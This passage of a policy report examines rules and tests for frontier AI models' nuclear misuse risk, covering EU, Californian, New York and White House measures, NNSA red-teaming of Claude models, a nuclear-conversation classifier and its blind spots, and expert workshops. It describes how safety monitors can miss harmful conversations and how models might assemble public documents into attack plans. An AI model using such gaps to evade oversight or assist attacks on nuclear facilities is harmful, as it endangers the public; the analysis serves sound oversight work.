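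There are reasonable replies to this criticism. Every participant could comment in writing on each draft, and the people who decided how to use the comments did not work for the companies. The drafters also needed information that providers had, such as how long an evaluation takes and what an outside tester can safely see. Article 56 of the Act gives the groups different roles. The AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and independent experts "may support the process". Companies complained too, as Meta's refusal to sign the code shows, and dozens of European companies asked the EU to delay its AI rules.

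The campaigners are right that a written comment is a poor substitute for a conversation with the person drafting the text. A big company can assign several lawyers to each draft, while a small research centre may have one person working on it part-time. This probably did little damage on nuclear risk, because CBRN misuse was on the list in every draft. Influence would have mattered more in the details of testing and outside evaluation, where fewer people could follow the argument.

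The Code partly meets the test of shared decision-making proposed at the start. All sectors could propose text, and independent experts controlled the drafting, but nobody outside government could block the Code, and the chairs did not have to answer each objection in writing. The Commission and the member states then assessed the finished Code and approved it on 1 August 2025. A nuclear standard would also need both stages, expert drafting and official approval, and the EU has shown that this process can work within a year when there is a legal deadline.

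### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", review it every year and comply with it. The law's full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

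California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also lists ways a model could contribute, including by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Anthropic may therefore still have duties on nuclear weapons in California, even though its main policy omits them. According to the policy, the company handles duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

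SB 53 sets no threshold of its own, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework. But the framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a group of developers and nuclear specialists agreed on a test for nuclear uplift, the existing law would require every large developer to explain how it had taken such work into account, and would require any company that wrote the test into its framework to run it.

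New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered CBRN weapons that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, and would have stopped developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53. The law no longer includes the ban on release, but it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's. New York is also setting up an office to oversee the law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

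Both laws could be short-lived. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan from a developer, evidently OpenAI, to write the rules of California, New York and an Illinois bill into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. The paper calls this "reverse federalism". The mention of nuclear weapons might survive under that plan. The White House's proposal would also override state AI laws, but without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), which still listed it as a proposal in July. If Congress overrode the state laws without a similar replacement, American developers would have no domestic legal duty that names nuclear misuse.

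### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The two-page text describes four layers of control: companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees all of it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

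In Mascellino's summary, the monitoring includes risks from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but not nuclear or radiological ones. The wording allows companies to add these but does not require it. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six companies in the accord, so it does not cover the one developer that has publicly measured radiological uplift in its own model.

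At first, the accord had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its controls by 31 December 2026. The companies also promised to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

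An auditor can do useful work under a voluntary agreement, but only on the questions it is asked. If a company's internal standard covers chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, the auditor can confirm that the controls operate as described without ever examining nuclear misuse. The quality of the auditors is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who will audit them, although Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements. Anthropic's policy is one possible model because it bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from serving as an outside reviewer of its risk reports. However, the rules for reviewers don't mention nuclear expertise, and Anthropic has to commission such a review only in limited circumstances.

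The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. These meetings are an obvious place for nuclear specialists to propose a standard, but so far they would have to ask for an invitation, since the accord is between the administration and six companies.

A related federal scheme is even less open. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. GCSP describes it as focused on cybersecurity. The government kept the framework confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, asked the president to publish it. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, but without the framework,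 outsiders cannot find out whether anybody checks models for nuclear risks during the access period.

### Which rules cover theft and sabotage?

A rule that names nuclear weapons may still leave much of nuclear security uncovered. The table shows how each text applies to two crimes, the theft of material for a bomb and the sabotage of a reactor to release radiation.

| Text | Force | Names nuclear harm? | Theft of bomb material | Sabotage of a reactor |
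|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | No | Only if the company chooses | Only if the company chooses |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary, backed by binding law | Yes | Yes, through "materials" | Very probably, as a radiological attack |
| California's SB 53 (in force 2026) | Binding | Yes | Probably, as a step towards a weapon | Doubtful |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Binding | Yes | Probably, as a step towards a weapon | Doubtful |
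| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary | Not in Mascellino's summary | No | Only as a cyber-attack |

It is doubtful whether SB 53 covers sabotage of a reactor, because a reactor is not a weapon. A court might decide that a saboteur had turned it into one, but a company writing its framework could easily conclude otherwise. SB 53's separate provision on cyber-attacks applies when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover a person who used a chatbot to plan a raid.

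California also excludes information that a model provides if the public could get it "in a substantially similar form" from another source. This protects developers from blame for repeating an encyclopaedia, but it is harder to apply when a model combines harmless public documents into an attack plan. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers each document, while a prosecutor could answer that the combination had never been published and was what helped the attacker. The EU Code avoids this dispute because its test is whether the model makes an attack significantly easier, wherever the information came from.

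## How can a shared test be built when the key information is secret?

The EU's Code calls on companies to assess whether their models make a nuclear attack significantly easier. To do this, they have to know what makes such an attack hard, and most of that information is secret. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this secrecy makes it hard for developers to design realistic tests or set thresholds.

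Suppose a developer asks its model to plan thefts from a storage vault. The company's engineers can see that the plans are well written, but not whether they would work, because they do not know how long real vaults withstand attack, how fast guards respond or which weaknesses the operator has already fixed. The developer cannot apply a threshold such as "half the plans are workable" until someone with that knowledge grades them.

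To get around this problem, the Forum's workshops with the VCDNP left out weapons design, the most secret part of the subject, and concentrated on civilian sites. This helped only partly, because the details of a site's security are also sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the facility. No single government could therefore give developers a complete set of these details.

A shared test is also hard to build because little of what a thief or saboteur needs to know is harmful on its own, and most of it has everyday uses. Architects read planning applications, insurers look for weak points in buildings, and banks schedule guard shifts. A nuclear security test therefore has to measure both the dangerous facts a model knows and how well it combines harmless ones. A company could not remove the ability to combine harmless facts without making the model worse at office work.

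Weapons design is different because some of the knowledge is clearly dangerous and governments know which parts. The best-documented attempt to test a commercial model against nuclear secrets concerns weapons.

### Anthropic and the NNSA

In April 2024, staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models, deliberately trying to get dangerous help from them. They worked in a top-secret environment, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet and moving on to a newer version, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such a setting before.

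Bringing the model to the secret information let the NNSA's specialists ask whatever they liked, but it left the company with less information. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) that the NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance", that the company does not publish the results, and that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests itself. The NNSA has good reason to be cautious, because a tester who told the company exactly which answer was alarming would also confirm that the answer was right.

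After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless much as a spam filter sorts email. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about developing nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could see, and they used it to build the classifier.

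The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on made-up conversations. It took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more, for a total of over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It then ran them through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA to check against the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

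This division of labour was sensible because the company could build a working filter without learning why each indicator mattered. A classifier also stays useful for longer than a red-team result, because a company can put the same filter in front of its next model, while findings about Claude 3 Sonnet are of little help in judging a model released two years later.

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier experimentally on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about this news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified these as harmless.

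There is less evidence that the classifier catches real offenders. As an example of success, Anthropic reports that it flagged prompts from the company's own red team, who did not know the classifier was running. That was a fair blind test, but the prompts were deliberately alarming. The classifier's indicators also concern weapons development, so a filter for people planning theft or sabotage would need its own. These would be harder to write because so much of the planning looks like ordinary work.

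### What happened next

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar filters with the NNSA. Five months later, in January 2026, the Forum mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and still listed shared tests that need no classified information as future work. No other developer appears to have announced a similar filter. Some may use one without saying so, but that would not help establish a common standard.

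Anthropic and the US government then fell out over a separate issue, the company's refusal to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

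Neither side seems to have announced what this meant for the nuclear tests. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work away from the company in September, yet Anthropic signed the White House accord that same month. The weapons tests in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview cover only chemical and biological risks. But the company had narrowed its main policy in February, so the lack of nuclear tests in the card is weak evidence that the NNSA had stopped testing.

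The episode shows a weakness in relying on one agency. A dispute unrelated to whether Claude could help someone build a bomb put at risk the only arrangement for testing this.

### What the classifier's scores leave open

In the published test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier labelled the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

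Every error was a missed harmful prompt. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8/5.2) must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts has given encouraging but weak evidence that its false-alarm rate is low. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would get this result 92% of the time. One that wrongly flags one in 100 would still get it 45% of the time, but would produce ten times as many false alarms in use.

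That difference becomes very large on a popular service. The table uses an invented example of 100 million conversations, 10 of which are harmful. A classifier that detects 95% of harmful conversations catches 9.5 of the 10 on average.

| False-alarm rate (illustrative) | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are real | Time to read them all, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 105,000 | 83,000 hours |
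| 0.1% | About 100,000 | 1 in 10,500 | 8,300 hours |
| 0.001% | About 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 84 hours |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the company would need about four people working full-time for a year to read the flagged conversations. After several thousand conversations about homework and the news, they would probably start to skim, just as guards stop checking an alarm that is always wrong.

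A second check can greatly reduce the number of conversations people have to read. If a tool like Anthropic's summaries filtered out 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, people would have to read only about 1,000 conversations, including nine of the ten harmful ones.

The share of traffic that the classifier covers can matter more than its accuracy. If it monitored a tenth of the conversations in this example, it would catch about one of the ten harmful ones. Raising its detection rate from 95% to 99% would hardly change that, while monitoring every conversation would catch eight or nine more.

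A standard that required only 95% detection and no false alarms would therefore leave out most of what matters. It would need to specify how many harmless conversations the test must include. By the same reasoning as in the weld test, showing with 95% confidence that a classifier's false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. The standard would also have to specify how much traffic the classifier covers, who reads the flags and how soon, and when the company should contact the authorities.

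Companies can estimate the false-alarm rate from real traffic, because almost every conversation is harmless, so almost every flag is a mistake. They can't estimate the detection rate that way, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations went undetected. For that they need realistic examples of harmful conversations, and they depend on the people who hold the secret information to provide them.

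### Testing without handing over the secrets

Government evaluators with security clearances, such as the NNSA's, can run the most realistic test because they know which answers are right and can ask questions that no company could write. But few governments have such evaluators, and a company that receives only a general verdict may not know what to fix.

Another option is to invent a nuclear plant. Specialists could write the public documents for this fictional plant, including planning applications, job advertisements and safety reports, and build in a weakness that no single document reveals. They would then compare how often people find the weakness with an AI model and with only a search engine. The difference would directly measure uplift. Since none of the material would be secret, a company in any country could run the test. The specialists could invent a new plant once the old one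 had appeared in models' training data.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for nuclear facilities. It would have the same limitation as RegLab's imaginary plant, since invented sites are tidier than real ones. It would also need a security review before release, because specialists asked to invent convincing vulnerabilities may well describe real ones they remember.

Biologists have more experience with unclassified proxy questions, which test a harmless skill similar to the dangerous one. In its Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic describes a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on part of the set, and the model scored 60% on the whole set. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. A model that does badly probably can't help to design a new biological weapon, but nobody knows what score should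 cause alarm, and the point at which a model becomes dangerous can be hard to spot when scores rise in small steps.

The major developers already share a different SecureBio test, on virology, through the Frontier Model Forum. Human experts average 22.1% on it, which is the threshold, and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. So competing companies will use the same test when an outside body writes it and it contains no state secrets. The companies would also have to agree on which version of a model to test. Anthropic includes versions without safeguards and reports the highest score. A company that tested only its finished product might get a lower score from an equally capable model.

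Proxy questions for nuclear security may be easier to write than the Forum's account of the obstacles suggests. Experts at its workshops repeatedly stressed that many of these misuse risks resemble those for critical infrastructure in general. A test could therefore ask a model to work out from public documents how an imaginary museum guards its paintings. This would measure the relevant skill without using any nuclear information, but it would miss what is special about nuclear sites, such as which equipment would release radiation if sabotaged.

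Such tests also become less useful as models improve. By February 2026, the models had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for its higher biological threshold that the results could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. A shared nuclear test would need continued funding for people to write new questions.

Developers can filter dangerous documents out of a model's training data. This is a safeguard rather than a test, but it could reduce what a test has to find. The Forum calls the effectiveness of filtering an open research question and cites work by the British government's AI Security Institute on filtering for open-weight models. Filtering is attractive for those models because users can strip out most other safeguards.

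Filtering training data suits weapons design better than facility security. To filter out everything sensitive about a country's nuclear sites, a developer would need a list of it, and that list would be one of the most useful documents an attacker could steal. Many of the documents about these sites are also harmless individually, so there would be no obvious reason to remove them. Even if they were removed, a model that can search the web could find them when a user asked.

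Testers could also check these methods against each other. A government laboratory could run its secret test and a public one on the same ten models, then publish only whether the two tests ranked the models in roughly the same order. If they did, companies elsewhere could use the public test with some confidence. Otherwise, everyone would learn that the public test was poor without the laboratory having to explain why.

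### Would another country trust the result?

Suppose a regulator in Brazil hears that an American model has passed a US government test. She cannot see the questions, so she has to trust that they suit plants guarded under Brazilian rules. She also has to trust that the US government would have admitted a bad result for an American company. After the events of 2026, she might wonder whether a company that had quarrelled with the president would get a fair test.

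There is no good way to build a shared test for weapons design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to help others make nuclear weapons, so the United States could not show its test questions to most countries even if it wanted to. Other governments can't check the results, so they can only accept or ignore them.

More states can contribute to tests of facility security, because every state with a nuclear plant has its own secrets and could write its own questions. A second government can also test the same model, and two results are more convincing than one, provided the testers did not share their questions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, access to the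 company's systems at various stages of development. That work was not specifically nuclear, but the arrangement could be extended to nuclear security.

The access was voluntary, however, and the two governments are close allies. A Chinese official would have little reason to accept their joint verdict, and most countries have no comparable institute. A regulator with a handful of staff may find it more useful to run or watch a test on a fictional plant herself than to take a better test on trust. She could ask local specialists to design a fictional plant that resembles those in her own country.

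### What civil society can check

In biology, outsiders can dispute a company's conclusions. After Anthropic published its finding on chemical and biological risks for Mythos 5.1, an outside group, MCNAIR, reviewed it and urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and carry out independent risk assessments. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the most recent automated test for the higher threshold dated from a system card released in May 2026. Outsiders cannot review the NNSA's results in this way because none are public.

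Outside groups could still check a good deal without seeing any secrets if companies and governments published the basic facts of each test. These include who ran it and when, which version of the model they used, whether its safeguards were on, and how many of the prompts were harmless. For example, readers can work out from three percentages in Anthropic's account that only about a quarter of its prompts were harmless.

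Civil society is also well placed to find out who gets flagged by mistake. Engineering students, hospital physicists, journalists and arms control researchers are among the people most likely to have innocent conversations about nuclear subjects, and many belong to universities or professional bodies that could collect complaints. A company can see which conversations were flagged, but it may never hear from a student who gave up on an assignment as a result.

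Only people with a security clearance could check whether the NNSA graded the answers correctly. A government could let a few independent specialists see the test and publish their opinion of it without revealing the evidence behind it. This would be useful, but most people who know enough to judge the test have worked for that government.

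## What have joint meetings of AI and nuclear experts produced?

Before 2025, AI developers and nuclear security specialists had little contact and so few chances to discuss a shared test. Several organisations have since brought the two groups together online, in Vienna and in California. The meetings have produced sensible recommendations and a set of principles, but no text that requires a named company or regulator to take action that outsiders could check.

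### The Vienna series

VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum held online meetings in July and October 2025 and consulted experts individually. The two organisations asked which abilities of frontier models would most help someone plan a theft or serious sabotage, how this risk differs from risks to other infrastructure, and who could reduce it. Case Lackner and Kara describe the participants only as representatives of the AI industry and international nuclear security experts, so outsiders cannot tell which companies or countries took part.

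The workshops' agenda left out weapons design, radioactive sources and the AI systems that plants install, so they offer little help with problems such as a corrupted AI pump monitor.

On 2 December, VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum held a half-day meeting in Vienna, followed by a panel with speakers from the Forum, Interpol, the IAEA and the Austrian Institute of Technology. The Forum supported this event too. Both parts took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Panellists wanted the two fields to agree on a common vocabulary, a modest but necessary aim because the fields use "safeguards" to mean different things. One suggestion was that states use their funding to enforce rules requiring that people can trace, reproduce and explain what an AI system does. That could work for research grants, but a company that needs no public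 money could ignore the rules.

Case Lackner and Kara's report, published the same month, draws three conclusions:

- Realistic attack scenarios and defences need input from both AI developers and nuclear security experts, because either group alone would misjudge the other's field.
- The two groups will have to share responsibility for reducing the risk.
- A disproportionate part of that responsibility will fall on the nuclear security community.

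One of the report's two recommendations is that developers and nuclear specialists keep up informal contact, for example through regular meetings where nobody is quoted by name. Civil society groups with close links to both sides could organise the meetings. VCDNP fits that description well, so the report is partly recommending more of its publisher's own work. But few people know both fields, and somebody has to introduce developers and nuclear specialists to each other. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation, has started a training programme for mid-career national security professionals. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy describes a week that the first group spent in the San Francisco Bay Area and stresses that AI developers and nuclear policymakers need shared literacy.

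The other recommendation is that nuclear security measures adapt as models change, which a fixed checklist cannot do. Case Lackner and Kara suggest that regulators and operators start with five areas: data management, analysis of the plant as a whole, cyber security, suppliers, and attempts to deceive or recruit staff. Analysing the whole plant matters because failures can have a common cause. An operator who examines cameras and door locks separately may overlook that both depend on one server, while an attacker who uses a model to search all the plant's documents might notice.

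### Should the nuclear side carry most of the burden?

Because nuclear facilities vary and details about them are secret, Case Lackner and Kara think it unrealistic to expect a model's safeguards to block every way of using it against every site. They argue that responsibility should be shared. In their view, developers should stop models from reconstructing non-public information, such as a facility's layout or a failure that an attacker could exploit. They want regulators and operators to assume that an attacker can gather and process whatever is public.

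The developers' task is difficult. If a model draws a plausible floor plan of a fuel store, the company cannot tell whether the plan is right, and the store's operator will not want to confirm it.

Case Lackner and Kara give several reasons why more of the burden will fall on the nuclear side. Judging the danger to a particular plant requires knowledge of that plant, and somebody has to repeat the judgement as models improve. An attacker can easily disable the safeguards on an open-weight model, and some developers may leave out adequate safeguards because they are in a hurry, unaware of the risk or malicious. A plant therefore has to be able to withstand an attacker using the least restricted model available, whatever the more careful companies do.

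This is a good argument for stronger defences at nuclear plants, but a weaker one for asking less of developers. The developer of an open-weight model loses almost all control over it at release, so testing before release is more important than it is for a chatbot that the company can correct later. If the tests were worrying, the developer could delay the release or warn regulators, and plant operators could use the time to change patrols or close a weak route. Operators cannot produce that warning themselves, and they cannot see what people ask a chatbot.

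The word "disproportionately" also does not specify who should pay. Extra guards are a yearly expense for an operator, which may pass it on to electricity customers. Developers could help pay for tests or training, even if only the operator can strengthen the doors.

Industry funding is a reason to look closely at this conclusion. The report is presented as independent research, but the Frontier Model Forum paid for the workshops, and Kara appeared on the December panel as the Forum's AI safety manager. His biography in the report mentions his work "in the AI industry" without naming the Forum. But Case Lackner comes from the nuclear side and used to be scientific secretary of the IAEA's Nuclear Security Guidance Committee. The Forum was also less definite in its own January 2026 update, where it leaned towards strengthening facilities but reported substantial uncertainty about what further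 measures were needed and which industry was best placed to take them. If the Forum had set out to shift the burden, it would probably have repeated the stronger claim.

### The Asilomar principles

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a Californian research centre that helped found VCDNP, held a larger meeting on 8 and 9 April 2026. It chose the Asilomar conference grounds, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. More than 100 people came from AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries, universities and other organisations. A private donor made the event possible, according to the centre's notice, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026).

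The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' conference programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists Case Lackner and people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind as speakers. The conference covered biological as well as nuclear dangers, and most of the nuclear discussion concerned weapons. One session was about what industry could achieve by regulating itself and how to improve red-teaming. None of the listed speakers worked for the IAEA or for a company that runs nuclear plants. Staff from these organisations may have been in the audience, but the organisations, which Case Lackner and Kara expect to carry most of the burden, had little visible part in the discussion.

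On 18 June the conference secretariat published seven principles. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, explain that the secretariat adopted the text on the basis of the experts' deliberations. It does not commit the companies and governments whose staff attended. Four of the principles deal with human survival, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation and strategic stability, and the use of AI in verification. The other three matter more for civilian nuclear security:

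- **Developers.** They should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make it easier to acquire or use weapons, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.
- **Inclusion.** All of humanity should benefit from AI. Restrictions on dangerous capabilities should go together with efforts to reduce the reasons why states and others want them.
- **Facilities.** AI must not enable attacks on nuclear or biological facilities. The principle calls for resilience against physical attacks and cyber-attacks, including those meant to enable theft or sabotage.

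The principle on facilities does not specify whether the operator, the state, the developer or all three should provide this resilience, a question Case Lackner and Kara tried to answer. The principle on developers is more specific, but "support stronger oversight" could mean anything from accepting an inspector to publishing a supportive blog post.

The principle on inclusion promises everyone benefits but no say in the rules. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) go further, arguing that those who bear the consequences of new rules should help to shape them. They warn that a process dominated by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. Their own conference did not fully meet this standard. The three speakers in its breakout group on international perspectives, who covered South Asia, China, and Europe and Russia, all worked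 at American institutions. Speakers elsewhere on the programme did come from South Korea, Switzerland and Britain.

Shaw and his co-authors report that several leading AI companies and multiple states, which they don't name, have endorsed the need for a continuing Asilomar process. However, it is much easier to agree that talks should continue than to accept a principle. A second conference is due in April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners. The organisers had promised an "agenda for action" after the first conference, but no separate agenda seems to have appeared.

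The organisers' most concrete idea, which is not among the seven principles, is a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose it in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. The forum would give the two groups a decision to make together, which none of the meetings so far has done. Its value would depend on what happened when a company disagreed. Herzog and his colleagues observe that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models.

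### What the US laboratories' experts recommended

The two series dealt mainly with people who misuse AI. A smaller American exercise covered AI used to guard a site, such as software that detects intruders at a fence. The NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security, which works with other countries to protect nuclear material, wanted to know what it should do about AI. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) reports the answers of 15 experts from four US national laboratories.

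The experts filled in a questionnaire and then took part in two discussions in August 2025. Some answered jointly with colleagues from the same laboratory, so there were fewer than 15 separate answers. More than half the people thanked in the report worked at Oak Ridge, and no AI company, plant operator or foreign regulator took part. The exercise is therefore good evidence of what American government specialists think, but not of what the office's foreign partners want.

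Nearly all the experts who responded thought the office should bring AI developers, nuclear security practitioners and regulators together. They believed it could explain to guards and managers what AI can do, and to developers what a nuclear site requires. Only one expert wanted the office to build its own AI tools.

Many also wanted the office to help its partners evaluate AI products, but generally did not want it to certify those products. One reason was that each state's competent authority sets the rules for its own facilities, so an American list of approved products could look like an attempt to do that job. Another was that testing large numbers of products would take more resources than the office has. The experts thought the office could do more good by showing partners how to test products.

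There is also a technical reason. One expert, who had led a test of commercial video software at a fenced perimeter using simulated intrusions, found that comparing detection rates and false alarms fairly took careful planning. Suppose product A detects 98 of 100 staged intrusions but raises 60 false alarms a night, while product B detects 94 and raises five. A site with plenty of staff and a second set of sensors might prefer A, but a site with two guards might be safer with B, because the guards would soon stop checking A's alarms. A certificate that both products had passed would not help either site choose, and it could go out of date with the next software update.

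Baweja and colleagues say the office would still need to do some testing, because it could not teach a method it had never tried. They propose a testbed, a site where people could try out cameras, access controls and other AI systems in a standard way. Foreign partners could learn from it, US reactor vendors could use it, and regulators could examine AI systems from licence applications there. It might then become hard to keep teaching a method separate from certifying products, because a vendor whose product did well would advertise the result, and a busy regulator might treat it as approval.

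The preference for methods makes things harder for countries with small regulators. A regulator with a handful of staff that asks which camera software is good enough would receive instructions for working it out. To help, the experts proposed training and case studies of what has worked elsewhere, and wanted the office to help partners write regulations. These proposals are reasonable, but they take longer than consulting a list of acceptable software.

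### An unofficial channel between the United States and China

Private meetings can also include people whose governments are on poor terms. On 5 December 2025, American and Chinese experts from outside government met at VCDNP's offices to discuss AI and nuclear energy. According to the chair's summary in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), the experts warned that competition must not become a race to the bottom on safety, security and non-proliferation. They thought the two countries were most likely to cooperate on technical matters and on preventing incidents.

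They recommended best-practice guidelines for AI in nuclear facilities and suggested a code of conduct as one way to share security practices and protect energy infrastructure. They also proposed that the two governments set up a working group on civil nuclear cooperation and explore how to stop non-state groups from misusing sensitive nuclear technology. The topics and organisers overlap with those of the Vienna series. VCDNP and the James Martin Center both helped to arrange the meeting. Similar recommendations from these events therefore show agreement within a small community, and are weaker evidence that separate groups have reached the same view.

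### Do any of these amount to a standard?

A usable standard needs five parts: a duty, a responsible party, a measure, a checker and a consequence. In an invented rule for a perimeter alarm, the plant operator (responsible party) must test the alarm every month (duty), and the alarm must detect at least 19 of 20 staged intrusions (measure). An inspector from the regulator reviews the results (checker). If the alarm fails the test, the operator must post extra guards until it passes (consequence). Without the measure, the operator would comply just by running the test, even if the alarm detected only 12 of the 20 intrusions.

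| Output | Duty | Responsible party | Measure | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna report | Yes, such as stopping models from reconstructing site layouts | Developers, regulators and operators as groups | None | None | None |
| Asilomar principles | Yes, such as assessing models before release | Developers for that duty, but nobody for protecting facilities | None | Only for AI that supports nuclear weapons decisions | None |
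| US laboratories' consultation | Suggested tasks, not duties | One US government office | Ways to measure benefits, with no pass mark | Left to each state's authority | None |
| US–China meeting | A proposal to write guidelines and a code | The two countries | None | None for nuclear security | None |

None of the organisers set out to write a finished standard, so it would be unfair to call these outputs failures. Berke and colleagues describe their principles as a first statement, open to refinement. But Shaw and colleagues argue that it is already time to develop shared standards and thresholds, and the table shows how much of that work remains.

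The lack of a measure matters most, because without one a checker has nothing to check. For example, one principle is that developers should assess new capabilities before release. To turn that into a standard, someone would have to choose the test, decide which result is too high, find an evaluator to repeat the test and decide what the company must do next. The EU's Code of Practice comes much closer to a standard because the AI Office checks compliance and companies can be fined, although each company still chooses its own measure.

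The laboratories' experts had a defensible reason for not setting a pass mark. They were advising an American office that has no authority over foreign plants, and they wanted each state to apply the method to its own requirements. That can work if the state then sets a requirement. The Vienna and Asilomar texts do not divide the work this way, so nobody knows who should supply the missing parts.

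### What private talks can and cannot do

People are more candid when nobody will quote them. An operator may admit that its staff ignore an alarm, or a developer that it does not know how to grade a model's answers about a fuel store. Off-the-record talks are also cheap and quick to arrange, and they can start while formal diplomacy is stalled. Shaw and his co-authors point out that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document, after negotiators had removed all language on AI from the draft.

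The same confidentiality makes it hard to build on what people say. If a developer's representative says in July that the company will test its next model for help with sabotage, nobody can quote the remark if the company releases the model in December without that test. The representative may also have changed jobs by then. Companies and regulators that were not invited, including many with the most to learn, find out little about what was said.

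Private understandings also have little legal use, even under a law such as California's SB 53 that gives weight to industry-consensus best practices. If forty people agreed on a practice at a workshop but nobody wrote it down, it is hard for a company to cite it or for an official to ask why the company ignored it.

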